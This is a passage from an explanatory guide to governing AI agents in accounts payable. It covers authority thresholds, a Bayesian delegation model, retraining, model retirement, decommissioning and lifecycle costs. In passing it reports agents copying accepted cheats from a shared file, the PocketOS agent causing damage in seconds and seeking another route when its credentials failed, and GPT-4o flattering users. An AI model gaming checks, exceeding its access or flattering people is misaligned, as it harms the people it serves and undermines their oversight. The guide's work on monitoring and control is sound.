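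The team should therefore follow a sample of invoices from arrival to payment, through every agent that handled them. In a test copy of the system, it could also plant an accepted shortcut in the shared file and see whether the agents copy it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record also seems sensible, although Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops them from spreading.

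### Keeping, widening or narrowing authority

Before the review, the company should decide what it will do in response to each result. Here are example thresholds for the matching agent, based on six months of checks.

| Outcome | Example threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 11 to 19 errors in 960 invoices | The agent keeps its authority and the checks continue |
| Widen | No more than 10 errors in 960, none of them serious | The agent may clear one more kind of invoice |
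| Narrow | 20 or more errors in 960, five or more in one month's 160, or any forbidden action | The owner removes the affected permission the same day |
| Retrain | At least half of the errors share a cause that a change could fix | The agent works with less authority until the new version passes its tests |
| Retire | Still over the limit after two rounds of retraining, or costlier per accepted invoice than a clerk or a script | The company ends the agent's authority and moves its work elsewhere |

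These thresholds make it harder to widen an agent's authority than to narrow it. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would trigger the monthly limit of five errors in about 2% of months, while one with a rate of 4% would trigger it in about 75% of months. The owner can act alone to narrow authority, but the risk owner should also have to approve any increase.

Any increase in the agent's authority should wait for the scheduled review. If the company instead widened authority after any month with no more than one error, an agent with a true error rate of 2.5% would have about a 9% chance of qualifying in a given month, but about a 43% chance of qualifying at least once in six months. The same agent would have about a one in a thousand chance of making no more than ten errors in 960 invoices.

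Several other recent proposals share Bara's preference for slow promotion and fast demotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a cooling-off period so that an agent doesn't keep gaining and losing the same permission. It also rules out promotion based on expired evidence, and doesn't treat skill at analysis as proof that an agent can act alone. Even if the supplier agent is good at recommending payment terms, for example, the company still needs separate evidence before letting it agree to them. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent automatically when a measure passed its threshold, which might happen after a model upgrade.

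Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out a more exact rule for each skill. An agent gains authority if people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed limit, and a person approves. If the company has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the agent's work must also meet the scorer's standard. One flaw in this rule is that an agent that needed no corrections in either period can't be promoted, because it hasn't improved. A company that borrows the rule should drop the requirement to improve once the correction rate is low enough. Weber and Taneja also recommend planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

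An agent should never gain certain permissions, however good its results are. Zhang and Zhang argue that a company can link authority to performance only if it also sets "a bound that no performance can move". In the invented team, the payment agent couldn't change a supplier's bank details even after two perfect years. Zhang and Zhang also warn against relying on evidence the agent can produce itself, such as its own record of completed tasks. Someone outside the agent's control should grade the sample.

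### A Bayesian model for adjusting authority

Fixed thresholds change an agent's authority in steps. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting it continuously using a Bayesian model, which starts with an estimate of how likely something is and updates that estimate with each new piece of evidence.

It assumes that the organisation already has a tested way of making the decision without AI. The final decision is a mixture:

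decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

The AI's authority, α, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the company has to decide how much cash to keep ready for next week's payments. Its usual forecast is €1,000,000 and the AI recommends €900,000. If α is 0.25, the company keeps €975,000.

The right α depends partly on conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether suppliers are about to demand earlier payment. Suppose that, based on past patterns, the company puts the chance of such a rush at 10%. The AI's reading of the latest news points to a rush with a probability of 60%. The model combines the two:

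(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

The company becomes a little more worried but doesn't simply adopt the AI's 60%. The model then calculates a risk score, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the company is about current conditions, D measures how sharply its belief has just changed, and C is the loss it expects under those conditions. The model chooses the α with the best expected result, now and in later periods, after subtracting several penalties. One penalty is α × BaR multiplied by a number that managers set, so a cautious company can set a higher number to give the AI less authority. The AI's stated confidence doesn't change α unless the underlying evidence changes too.

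If the company became certain that the worst conditions had arrived, H would be zero, which would make the whole risk score zero, however large the expected loss. Other penalties in the model might still limit the AI's authority, and Dixon says organisations could use a different risk measure.

Dixon compared the model with five simpler rules in simulated financial markets. The model came first when the AI was unstable, improving or good. When the AI was always poor, a simpler rule that pulls decisions back towards the established method did slightly better. But Dixon scored them all on the goal the model was built to pursue, which makes its wins less impressive.

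In tests on historical market data, the model did better than following the AI alone when the AI was unreliable, but much worse when the AI was reliable. Dixon compared the two using the Sharpe ratio, which measures investment returns relative to their risk. With an unreliable AI, the model achieved 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the AI alone. With a reliable AI, the model achieved 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone.

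The model also has several requirements that accounts payable often can't meet. Someone must be able to mix the recommendations, but a clerk can't choose an option 25% of the way between "approve" and "reject". The model also requires a short list of possible conditions, estimates of how often one follows another, and the likely loss under each. Finally, the company must learn fairly quickly how its decisions turned out, but a false invoice may go unnoticed for months. Forecasting daily cash meets these requirements much better than approving individual invoices.

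For invoices, the team could use a much simpler Bayesian calculation. Suppose its launch tests lead it to expect two errors per 100 invoices, and it gives that expectation as much weight as 100 real cases. After finding six errors in 400 invoices, it would estimate the error rate as:

(2 + 6) ÷ (100 + 400) = 1.6%

As the team checks more invoices, the starting expectation matters less. If the agent gets a new model, the team should give the old results much less weight or start again.

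## Retraining an agent or replacing its model

If a review finds that most of an agent's errors share a cause, the company may decide to retrain it. Retraining is any deliberate change meant to alter how an agent works, and it rarely resembles training an employee. A clerk who is told once that a supplier now prints its discount on page two will usually remember. An invoice-matching agent given the same correction can fix the current invoice and then repeat the mistake on the next one, because the correction is lost when the task ends unless someone stores it.

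A change to an agent reaches all its copies at once, and staff can try it on 500 old invoices overnight. But it can also damage work that the agent used to do well. Nobody expects a clerk to come back from a course on Irish VAT worse at reading delivery notes, but a similar change to an agent can easily have that effect. (All figures for the invented team in this section are illustrative.)

### Six kinds of change

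| Change | What it can fix | What it can break | How to undo it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A rule or goal that was vague or missing | Tasks that depended on the old wording | Restore the old text | Owner |
| Reference material, such as price lists | Missing or outdated facts | Searches that used to find the right document | Restore the old files and search index | Owner, after whoever maintains the documents has checked them |
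| Stored memory | A false "fact" kept from earlier work | Useful knowledge about suppliers | Restore a saved copy, which loses anything stored since | Owner |
| Tools | Lack of access to a record or calculation | The limits on what the agent can do | Remove the tool and reverse what the agent did with it, where possible | Owner and risk owner |
| Further training of the model | Poor judgement that better instructions haven't cured | Abilities that the training examples didn't cover | Return to the earlier model | Owner and risk owner |
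| Replacement of the model | Weak reasoning, high cost or a withdrawn model | Almost anything | Switch back while the supplier still offers the old model | Owner and risk owner |

Some changes to instructions also need the risk owner's approval because they widen the agent's authority. For example, adding the single sentence "You may accept price rises of up to 3%" lets the agent make a decision that a clerk used to make.

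Giving an agent new reference material can cause errors, because the agent has to find the right page in it. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how often a replacement search system fails on queries that the old one handled correctly. In accounts payable, for example, a new search tool might be better at finding current price lists but miss a scanned contract that the old tool always found.

Replacing an agent's model causes trouble when the new model has to use notes written by the old one. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tests this and an upgrade that converts only half of the memory's search index. A half-finished conversion may produce no error message, so someone should count the converted entries before the agent goes back to work.

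Fine-tuning means training a model further on the company's own examples. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent, which improved accuracy but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it had to repeat the work for every new model. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. For most companies, improving the agent's instructions and reference material is a better first step than fine-tuning.

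### Finding the fault before fixing it

Suppose that 12 of the 20 errors in a review are invoices on which the matching agent accepted too high a price. If the file contained everything the agent needed, the fault is probably in the agent. But the purchasing system might still show last year's prices, which is a fault in the data. Or buyers might agree new prices by phone and never record them, which is a fault in the process that no new model will fix. Supervision could also be at fault. If clerks have been correcting these invoices for months without telling the agent's owner, the owner had no reason to fix the problem.

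A simple way to tell these causes apart is to give the 12 files to two clerks without showing them the agent's decisions. If the clerks make the same mistakes, the company should examine the data and the process before it changes the agent. The team should also check the change log for changes made shortly before the errors began.

The World Economic Forum wants the plan for any improvement to state what will change, why, and how the team will validate it. Sometimes staff need clearer advice about which work to give the agent, and the software doesn't need to change.

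### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows what can happen when several changes overlap. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which replaced the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
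- On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the length of the agent's messages. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the instructions one at a time.

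A developer with far more testing staff than an accounts-payable team missed the effect of two short sentences. The team should therefore make one change, test it, and let it run for a while before making the next. When two changes have to go together, such as a new model and the instructions rewritten for it, the team should treat them as one version and keep everything else fixed.

### A paired test on 500 old invoices

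Before releasing a new version, the team tests it on old invoices whose correct answers are already known. An ordinary sample of 500 might produce only ten errors, too few for a useful comparison, so the team includes many difficult invoices. It also reruns the old version instead of relying on its original results, because an agent can answer the same question differently on different days. If the team chose invoices that the old version once got wrong, almost any rerun, even of the old version, would look like an improvement.

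| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 435 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

The new version corrects 30 errors and makes 15 new ones, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. If the two versions were really equally good, the 45 invoices on which only one was right would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures how far the split is from even:

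(30 − 15)² ÷ (30 + 15) = 5.0

A result at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), or about 3.6% by an exact calculation. The new version is therefore probably more accurate on invoices like these, but the gain may be smaller than three points on the team's ordinary invoices, which are easier.

The test counts every error equally, so someone still has to read the 15 new ones. If all 30 corrected errors were wrong cost codes, at one harm point each, the change removes 30 points. If the new errors are 13 wrong codes at one point each and two duplicate payments at 20 points each, the change adds 53. The team would be right to reject this version even though it makes fewer mistakes. If the 15 new errors all involve one supplier's handwritten delivery notes, the team could accept the version and send that supplier's invoices to a clerk.

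Even a better model normally makes some new errors. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times per question. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.5's average score was 7.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. A change counted as reliable only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. All nine comparisons contained both gains and losses. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers varied, so reliable changes would probably be less common in work that a model nearly always gets right.

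Some losses come from how the new model formats its answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under marking that ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not care, but accounting software that expects "1250.00" may reject "€1,250". The paired test should therefore run through a test copy of the real accounting software.

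The team can't safely guess which invoices will go wrong and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in three kinds of task and found none that worked in all three. A single run can also mislead. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which one run per question missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. At the least, the team should rerun the 45 invoices several times before drawing conclusions about any of them.

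The organisation should also hold back some invoices for a final test, because if staff rewrite the instructions ten times and keep the version with the best score, part of that score is luck.

### Releasing the new version

The new version then handles a small share of live work, perhaps 5% of the invoices that the agents finish alone, or about 20 per working day. Clerks check all 200 invoices over two weeks, which takes about 17 hours. If they find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. The supplier agent's work would be better split by supplier, so that nobody gets emails from two versions in the same conversation.

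A small release helps only if the team measures the right things. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

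A supplier agent could fail in the same way. If a new version gave in more easily, suppliers would send friendlier replies and the team would see fewer complaints, but the company would pay for goods it never received. The team should count what the agent conceded, and take it seriously when a clerk says the emails sound odd.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and had changed the model's instructions by late Sunday to limit the harm. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The invented team's agents would finish 400 invoices in one working day. The team should save the old model setting, instructions, reference files, memory and tool permissions together, because old instructions may not suit a new model. It should also practise switching back before the release. Switching back won't undo emails or payments already sent, so the team also needs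 a list of everything the new version did.

Finally, the owner renews the authorisation, as the payment agent's record requires after any change of model. The forum says that a person should review updates and that software shouldn't apply them automatically. The updated record should show which sections changed and why.

### When a supplier withdraws the model

A company can usually choose when to change an agent's instructions, but the developer decides when to retire a hosted model. Requests to the model fail after its retirement date. The notice periods below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent page and a Google page from May 2026.

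| Developer | Notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, and possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Google | Announces the date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before retirement | Gemini 2.0 Flash: retired on 1 June 2026 |

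Under these policies, a retirement can still surprise a company. OpenAI can retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, and it gave GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-4o three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A fine-tuned model retires with the model it was built on. Companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock may have different retirement dates from those Anthropic lists. But Anthropic publishes earliest retirement dates for its current models, usually about a year after release, so a company can estimate when the next change will come.

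Sixty days is a short time to replace a model. Marshall reports an October 2026 survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took over a month. In 45% of cases, performance dropped enough to require rework or the company went back to the old model, which is not possible once that model has been retired.

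Many developers replace a retired model only after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined changes to public code on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. Leaving that service also required a rewrite, which may have encouraged people to plan. Public code includes many hobby projects, and only 40% of the late changes were repairs to something in use, so a finance department should be late less often than these figures suggest. But popular projects moved on time no more often than obscure ones, and projects that faced a second retirement were late as often as before.

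Kim found that some developers learned about a model's retirement only when requests failed, and noted that a warning email is useless if it goes to a contractor who created the account. The analyst who set up the supplier agent might well have been the only person to receive such an email. The register should give the earliest retirement date beside each agent's model version, and retirement notices should go to a shared address that the owner and deputy both read.

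Failures can also be silent. In about 8% of the genuine moves Kim checked, the software had hidden the error, and one pet app identified every dog as a golden retriever. If the matching agent's software treated "no answer" as "no problem found", it would clear every invoice. When it gets no answer, it should pass the invoice to a person instead.

A model can change without any requests failing. Google offers model names that always point to its latest stable version, which saves work but lets Google replace the model without the company's approval. In May 2025, developers complained in a forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, that Google had redirected requests for a preview model dated 25 March to one dated 6 May. One developer wrote that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. These are users' accounts, and Google had warned that previews could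 change. Even so, the company should avoid both previews and automatic names for its agents, log the model version reported with each reply, and run 20 known invoices every morning to detect changes.

Preparation makes each move to a new model easier. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first move at the company Tursio took a couple of months, but that a set procedure with a collection of tests cut this to a couple of weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the replacement cycle at roughly 12 months and uses the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. The team must record the old model's answers to the 500 invoices before the shutdown, or it can't run the paired test afterwards.

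The amount of code needed to move an agent to a new model depends on how the company has customised the agent. In Kim's data, the median change added six lines for software that only sent instructions to a model, 63 for agents with tools and 693 for software with a fine-tuned model. The invented team would need to budget for a move about once a year. If no replacement passes its tests in time, the team should remove the permissions the agent can't safely use and have clerks take over that work on a planned date, before the old model stops responding.

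## Decommissioning an agent

If an agent's model is about to disappear and no replacement passes its tests, the company may have to retire the agent altogether. Decommissioning means ending an agent's authority and access, moving its work elsewhere and keeping the required records. The work it did still has to go to someone, and this is usually harder than switching off the software. (All figures for the invented team in this section are illustrative.)

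### Reasons to retire an agent

A company may also retire an agent because its work is still too poor or too expensive after retraining. The matching agent might no longer be needed if most suppliers switch to electronic invoices that a script can match. A company should also retire an agent if nobody will own it, or if it has caused an incident so serious that the company no longer wants to risk using it.

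These reasons are easy to miss when an agent still partly works. *AI Agent Offboarding* (Carter, 2026), a trade-press guide, lists some signs: staff bypass the agent, they routinely correct its work, another tool now does the same job, or nobody can say which systems it touches. If nobody knows which systems the agent touches, the company can't predict what will break without it. The safest way to find out is probably to pause the agent on a quiet day, without deleting anything, and see who reports problems.

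### Stopping an agent in an emergency

In a planned closure, the agent keeps its access until someone has dealt with its open work. In an emergency, the company cuts off the agent's access before dealing with that work.

If the supplier agent starts offering early payment to every supplier, a clerk who notices should be able to stop it at once, without first finding its owner or proving that something is wrong. According to a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), organisations most often cut off an agent by disabling its identity or revoking the session tokens that keep it logged in. Doing both is safer, because an agent that has already logged in may be able to carry on after IT disables its identity.

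The company should keep the agent's memory and logs unchanged at this stage, because it will need them to find out what happened. It then lists everything the agent did, corrects any wrong records and writes to the suppliers who received the offer. Clerks take over the open conversations. The agent stays off until its owner and the risk owner both approve a restart. If they haven't approved one within 30 days, the company could begin a planned closure.

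An emergency stop can only limit the harm an agent does. The coding agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds, before anyone could have stopped it, so restricting what agents can access is still the main protection.

### Australian and British advice

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers decommissioning in its last three statements, which set out what government agencies must do when they retire an AI system. The standard applies to AI systems in general.

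| Statement | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 40. Create a decommissioning plan | List the parts to shut down or reuse, and give the reason. Work out the effects on operations, on the people involved and on legal duties. Tell employees, partners and users when and why the system will close |
| 41. Shut down the AI system | Keep compliance records, including records of the retirement itself. Disable the system's dedicated components. Wipe or reuse servers and storage, and leave no data in cloud services |
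| 42. Finalise documentation and reporting | Record what happened, the decisions and the lessons. Give a final report to the people concerned, including any effects on continuing operations |

Statement 41 requires agencies to keep records and to wipe storage, so someone has to copy the records elsewhere before wiping starts. Under statement 40, agencies should also consider reviewing how well the system worked over its whole life. A company might skip this review if it was unhappy with the agent, but the review could help it avoid buying a similar one.

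*Decommissioning assets*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers retiring any kind of digital asset, including software and data. It recommends that organisations think about an asset's retirement from the start of the buying process. They should then check that their records of the asset are accurate and find out what else its removal would affect. In the NCSC's example, removing a temperature control could cause every device in the room to overheat, even though the removal seems to affect only the temperature.

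The NCSC puts more emphasis than the Australian statements on being able to restore the old system. Organisations should save everything they would need to do this, including the system's settings, and test at least the key parts of the recovery plan. They should not destroy anything until the replacement works. Afterwards, they should check that the old system has been shut down, update their inventory and keep watching for unexpected effects.

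With an agent, going back is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, so the replacement then has to work the first time.

### What agents add to ordinary software retirement

The Digital Transformation Agency has since published an addendum for AI agents, which Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes as best-practice guidance. The general rules still apply, but the addendum adds three tasks to statement 41: shutting down each agent's processes, decommissioning its data or memory, and removing or reusing its own tools, logs and other resources.

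This list is sensible but incomplete. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may have taken on work that isn't on any process chart. For example, the matching agent might have started noting which suppliers send the same invoice twice, and clerks might now rely on those notes. The owner should therefore read a month of the agent's activity log as well as its authorisation record.

An ordinary program that can't reach the matching agent will usually report an error or stop. Another agent may instead look for a different way to reach its goal, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credentials didn't match. Before the matching agent stops, the team should change the instructions and permissions of the payment and supplier agents so that they get the matching results from a clerk.

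An agent's memory can also contain useful knowledge, such as the fact that one supplier always bills for delivery separately. A clerk should check these notes and move the true ones to the team's guide before anyone deletes the memory.

### The steps and who takes them

Here is a planned closure of the matching agent.

| Step | Who is responsible | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List dependent systems and agents | Owner, with IT | They find that the payment and supplier agents both use its results |
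| 2. Choose who takes the work | Accounts-payable manager | A script takes exact matches and clerks take the rest |
| 3. Rehearse the handover | Accounts-payable manager | Clerks process some invoices without the agent for a week |
| 4. Tell staff and customers | Owner | Staff learn the date and the new procedure. Suppliers, who take the place of customers here, get a new contact if theirs changes |
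| 5. Stop new tasks | IT administrator | New invoices go to the script and the clerks |
| 6. Finish or transfer open tasks | Owner | The agent finishes what it can in two days, and named clerks take the rest |
| 7. Revoke credentials and delegated permissions | Security staff | They end its sessions, keys and account, and any access that colleagues gave it |
| 8. Stop scheduled jobs | IT administrator | The accounting system no longer starts the agent each night |
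| 9. Keep or delete records and memory | Records manager | The company keeps what the law requires and deletes what it no longer needs |
| 10. Check for remaining activity | Someone who didn't do steps 7 and 8 | They try the old keys and search the logs |
| 11. Close the register entry | Owner, with the risk owner's signature | The entry shows the date, the reason, who has the work and where the records are |

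UK Government Security likewise advises government departments to start from their list of assets and involve each asset's owner. If the owner has already left, the company should appoint a new owner for the closure, because somebody has to decide when the open work is finished.

The personnel department helps with steps 2 and 3. The World Economic Forum makes personnel staff responsible for adjusting roles, training and incentives when an organisation introduces agents, and clerks need the same help when work comes back to them. An approver who is appraised on catching planted errors shouldn't get a poor rating because she spent the month matching invoices.

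Revoking credentials at step 7 can break another agent that shares the same key, so IT should check what else uses each key. Scheduled jobs may keep running after the credentials are revoked, because they may use a different account. A check the following week won't find a job that runs only at the end of the quarter, so the person doing step 10 should check again after the next quarter ends.

For step 9, Carter recommends securing the evidence before cleaning up, and sorts what an agent leaves behind into records that the law requires, working material to archive, and temporary context to delete. In the invented team, the log of which invoices the agent cleared belongs with the accounting records. Its test results could go into the archive, and old copies of suppliers' price lists should be deleted. Deleting the agent may not delete its memory, which is sometimes stored in a separate database.

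The organisation should keep the agent's register entry on file after closing it. A supplier might dispute an invoice a year later, and whoever investigates will need to know that an agent handled it.

### When 8,000 invoices come back

If the matching agent stops, the 8,000 invoices that the agents finish alone each month return to people. At six minutes each, that is:

8,000 × 6 ÷ 60 = 800 hours

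This is five full-time jobs of 160 hours a month, or about 67 hours for each of the 12 staff. The invoices took three minutes each before the agents arrived, but clerks who haven't matched simple invoices for two years will be slower at first. They will also still have the 2,000 difficult invoices to handle.

The agents freed about 350 hours of staff time a month. Without them, the team would be 450 hours short each month, even if staff dropped all the work they had taken on since the agents were introduced. At six minutes per invoice, 4,500 invoices would be waiting after the first month and 9,000 after the second. Suppliers would start ringing about late payments, which would take up more of the clerks' time.

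The estimate depends heavily on the six minutes, which is a guess until someone tests it.

| Assumption | Invoices for people | Minutes each | Hours a month | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks work at their old speed | 8,000 | 3 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Planning figure | 8,000 | 6 | 800 | 5 |
| Clerks turn out to be slower | 8,000 | 9 | 1,200 | 7.5 |
| A script clears 5,000 exact matches | 3,000 | 6 | 300 | 1.9 |

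Switching the agent off for one day a year is a useful drill, but a team can pass it without being able to cope for a month, because people can put off their other work for a day. One day's 400 invoices would take each person about three hours and 20 minutes.

Carter suggests removing the automation for a week in a low-risk workflow and watching where people hesitate or work piles up. The accounts-payable team could do this with a random fifth of a week's invoices. Those 400 invoices would take 40 hours and cost €1,920 at €48 an hour. The manager would learn how long an invoice really takes to process by hand and how many mistakes the clerks make. She might also discover that half the clerks no longer have access to the purchasing system, because nobody renewed it after the agent took over.

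The team has to do this while the agent still works. If it waits for an emergency stop, it will discover the missing log-ins on the same day that 400 invoices arrive. The Australian standard separately requires plans to keep critical systems running during disruptions, so an agency shouldn't leave this until it retires the agent.

If the rehearsal shows a shortage, the company can write the script first, hire temporary staff, or move the work back a quarter at a time. The script looks best here because it cuts the work to 300 hours, which fits within the 350. If the agent's work is poor but not dangerous, the company could keep the agent running with less authority until the script is ready.

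### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known case of a company giving work to AI and then moving some of it back to people. In February 2024, its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cost had played too large a part in the decision. Finextra quoted him as saying that the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting remote workers, in an arrangement he compared to driving for Uber, so that customers could always reach a person.

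Klarna never retired the chatbot, although many headlines treated the experiment as over. Siemiatkowski replied that AI was getting more customer-service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By November 2025, Klarna estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said that AI answers the easy questions and that people, some of them recruited from Klarna's own customers, help those who want a human. He told a podcast that satisfaction with the new recruits was "through the roof", according to CX Dive, though he was judging his own scheme. Meanwhile, Klarna's total workforce has kept shrinking. The company reported a 49% fall between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and Siemiatkowski expects the number of employees to drop from just over 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according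 to Mitchell (2026) in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*.

On 1 November 2026, International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna and Ford among companies rehiring because AI had disappointed them. Sixteen days later, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another AI product, a personal assistant that shops for customers. So Klarna has partly returned to human service while still expanding its use of AI.

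Klarna's experience is evidence that a company may need people again after handing their work to AI. It is much weaker evidence about shutting an agent down completely, because the chatbot kept answering most questions throughout. Klarna also still had human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that outside firms were supplying "the few thousand human agents" when the recruitment began.

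Even so, Klarna couldn't simply call back the people whose work the chatbot had taken over. They had worked for outsourcing firms, and Siemiatkowski says they moved on to other clients. An accounts-payable team would have more trouble finding replacements, since it can't recruit its suppliers to check their own invoices. If the team expects to need its former clerks, it should find out whether and how soon they would return.

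### How many organisations have a retirement process

Few organisations seem to have a formal process for decommissioning agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, found one at only 21% of the organisations in its survey, which collected 418 responses in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned and helped design the survey, and it benefits if the results alarm people.

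In the same survey, 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions periodically and 52% had a process for creating or onboarding agents, compared with the 21% for retirement (Token Security, 2026). An interest in selling security products doesn't easily explain this gap. It might exist because agents are new, and a company that launched its first agent last year may not have had to retire one yet.

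The survey also found unknown agents at 82% of organisations, but that figure doesn't show how many of the agents were abandoned. Some may be useful tools that employees built recently.

An abandoned agent is more dangerous if its passwords and keys still work, and they often will. Akeyless, which sells credential management tools, found that every organisation it surveyed gave agents some long-lived credentials, and that only 45% used any short-lived ones. In a SANS Institute survey described in SC Media's *Survey*, 92% of organisations didn't change their machine credentials every 90 days.

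There is some evidence that attackers exploit this. Sophos, another security company, surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders about the causes of identity-based attacks. ASIS International reports that poor management of non-human accounts was among the causes in about 41% of cases. That category includes both accounts without an owner and keys that programmers left in code, so the share due to abandoned agents is unknown and could be small.

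A company can guard against forgotten agents by making every agent's credentials expire after 90 days unless the owner renews them. The renewal reminder should also go to the owner's deputy, in case the owner is away.

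## Paying for an agent's whole life

An owner can renew an agent's credentials every 90 days and still have no money to check its work. Something similar happened in the invented accounts-payable team, where the matching agent kept running after its one-year project budget ended. To prevent this, a company needs a funded life-cycle plan, which assigns money in advance for an agent's operation, supervision, review, retraining and decommissioning. (All figures for the invented team in this section are illustrative.)

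### Why project funding leaves so much out

Companies often pay for new systems as projects, each with a budget, a manager and an end date. The manager has to deliver a working agent by that date, so she budgets for developers, licences and tests. Reviews and model changes come after the project ends, and shutting the agent down may be years away. Including these later costs would also make her proposal look more expensive than a rival that left them out.

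The later costs fall on several departments. *Unlocking agentic value*, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, gives one of the more useful breakdowns. The first item is tokens, the fragments of text that AI suppliers count when they bill for a model's work.

| Cost | Who pays, according to EY | Usually in the business case? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and calls to the model | IT or the business unit | Yes |
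| Subscriptions and licences | Procurement or IT | Yes |
| Platform infrastructure | IT | Yes |
| Governance, including human review | Risk or internal audit | No |
| Organisational change, including staff training | Operations or personnel | No |
| Failures and recovery | Finance | No |
| Possible future taxes on agents | Risk, legal or finance | No |

EY sells advice on this problem. It gives no survey evidence for the last column and doesn't say how large each cost usually is, but a company can easily check the list against its own accounts. The taxes are speculative, and EY's *What is the true cost of an AI agent?* (2026) replaces them with a broader category for compliance.

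When an agent handles accounts payable, the IT department might pay the model supplier while the finance department gets the staff hours the agent frees. Finance has little reason to ask whether it still needs the agent, because the agent costs it nothing. IT can see the bill but not the benefit, so it might cut an agent that is well worth the money.

### A three-year budget

Here is a budget for the team's three agents together.

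| Cost | Calculation | Three-year total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, including launch tests and staff training | Once | €120,000 | 16% |
| Models and platform | €60,000 a year | €180,000 | 24% |
| Human checking | 200 hours a month at €40, or €96,000 a year | €288,000 | 38% |
| Reviews | €20,000 a year | €60,000 | 8% |
| Changes, such as a new model | €25,000 a year | €75,000 | 10% |
| Closure | Once | €30,000 | 4% |
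| Total | | €753,000 | 100% |

A one-year project budget might have covered only the build and the first year of models and platform, which come to €180,000, less than a quarter of the full cost. The team receives 360,000 invoices in three years, so the whole plan costs about €2.09 per invoice. A manager who saw only the bills for models and platform would put the cost at €0.50 per invoice.

The largest cost is the two approvers' 200 hours a month. At €48 an hour, the rate in earlier examples, the total would rise to €810,600.

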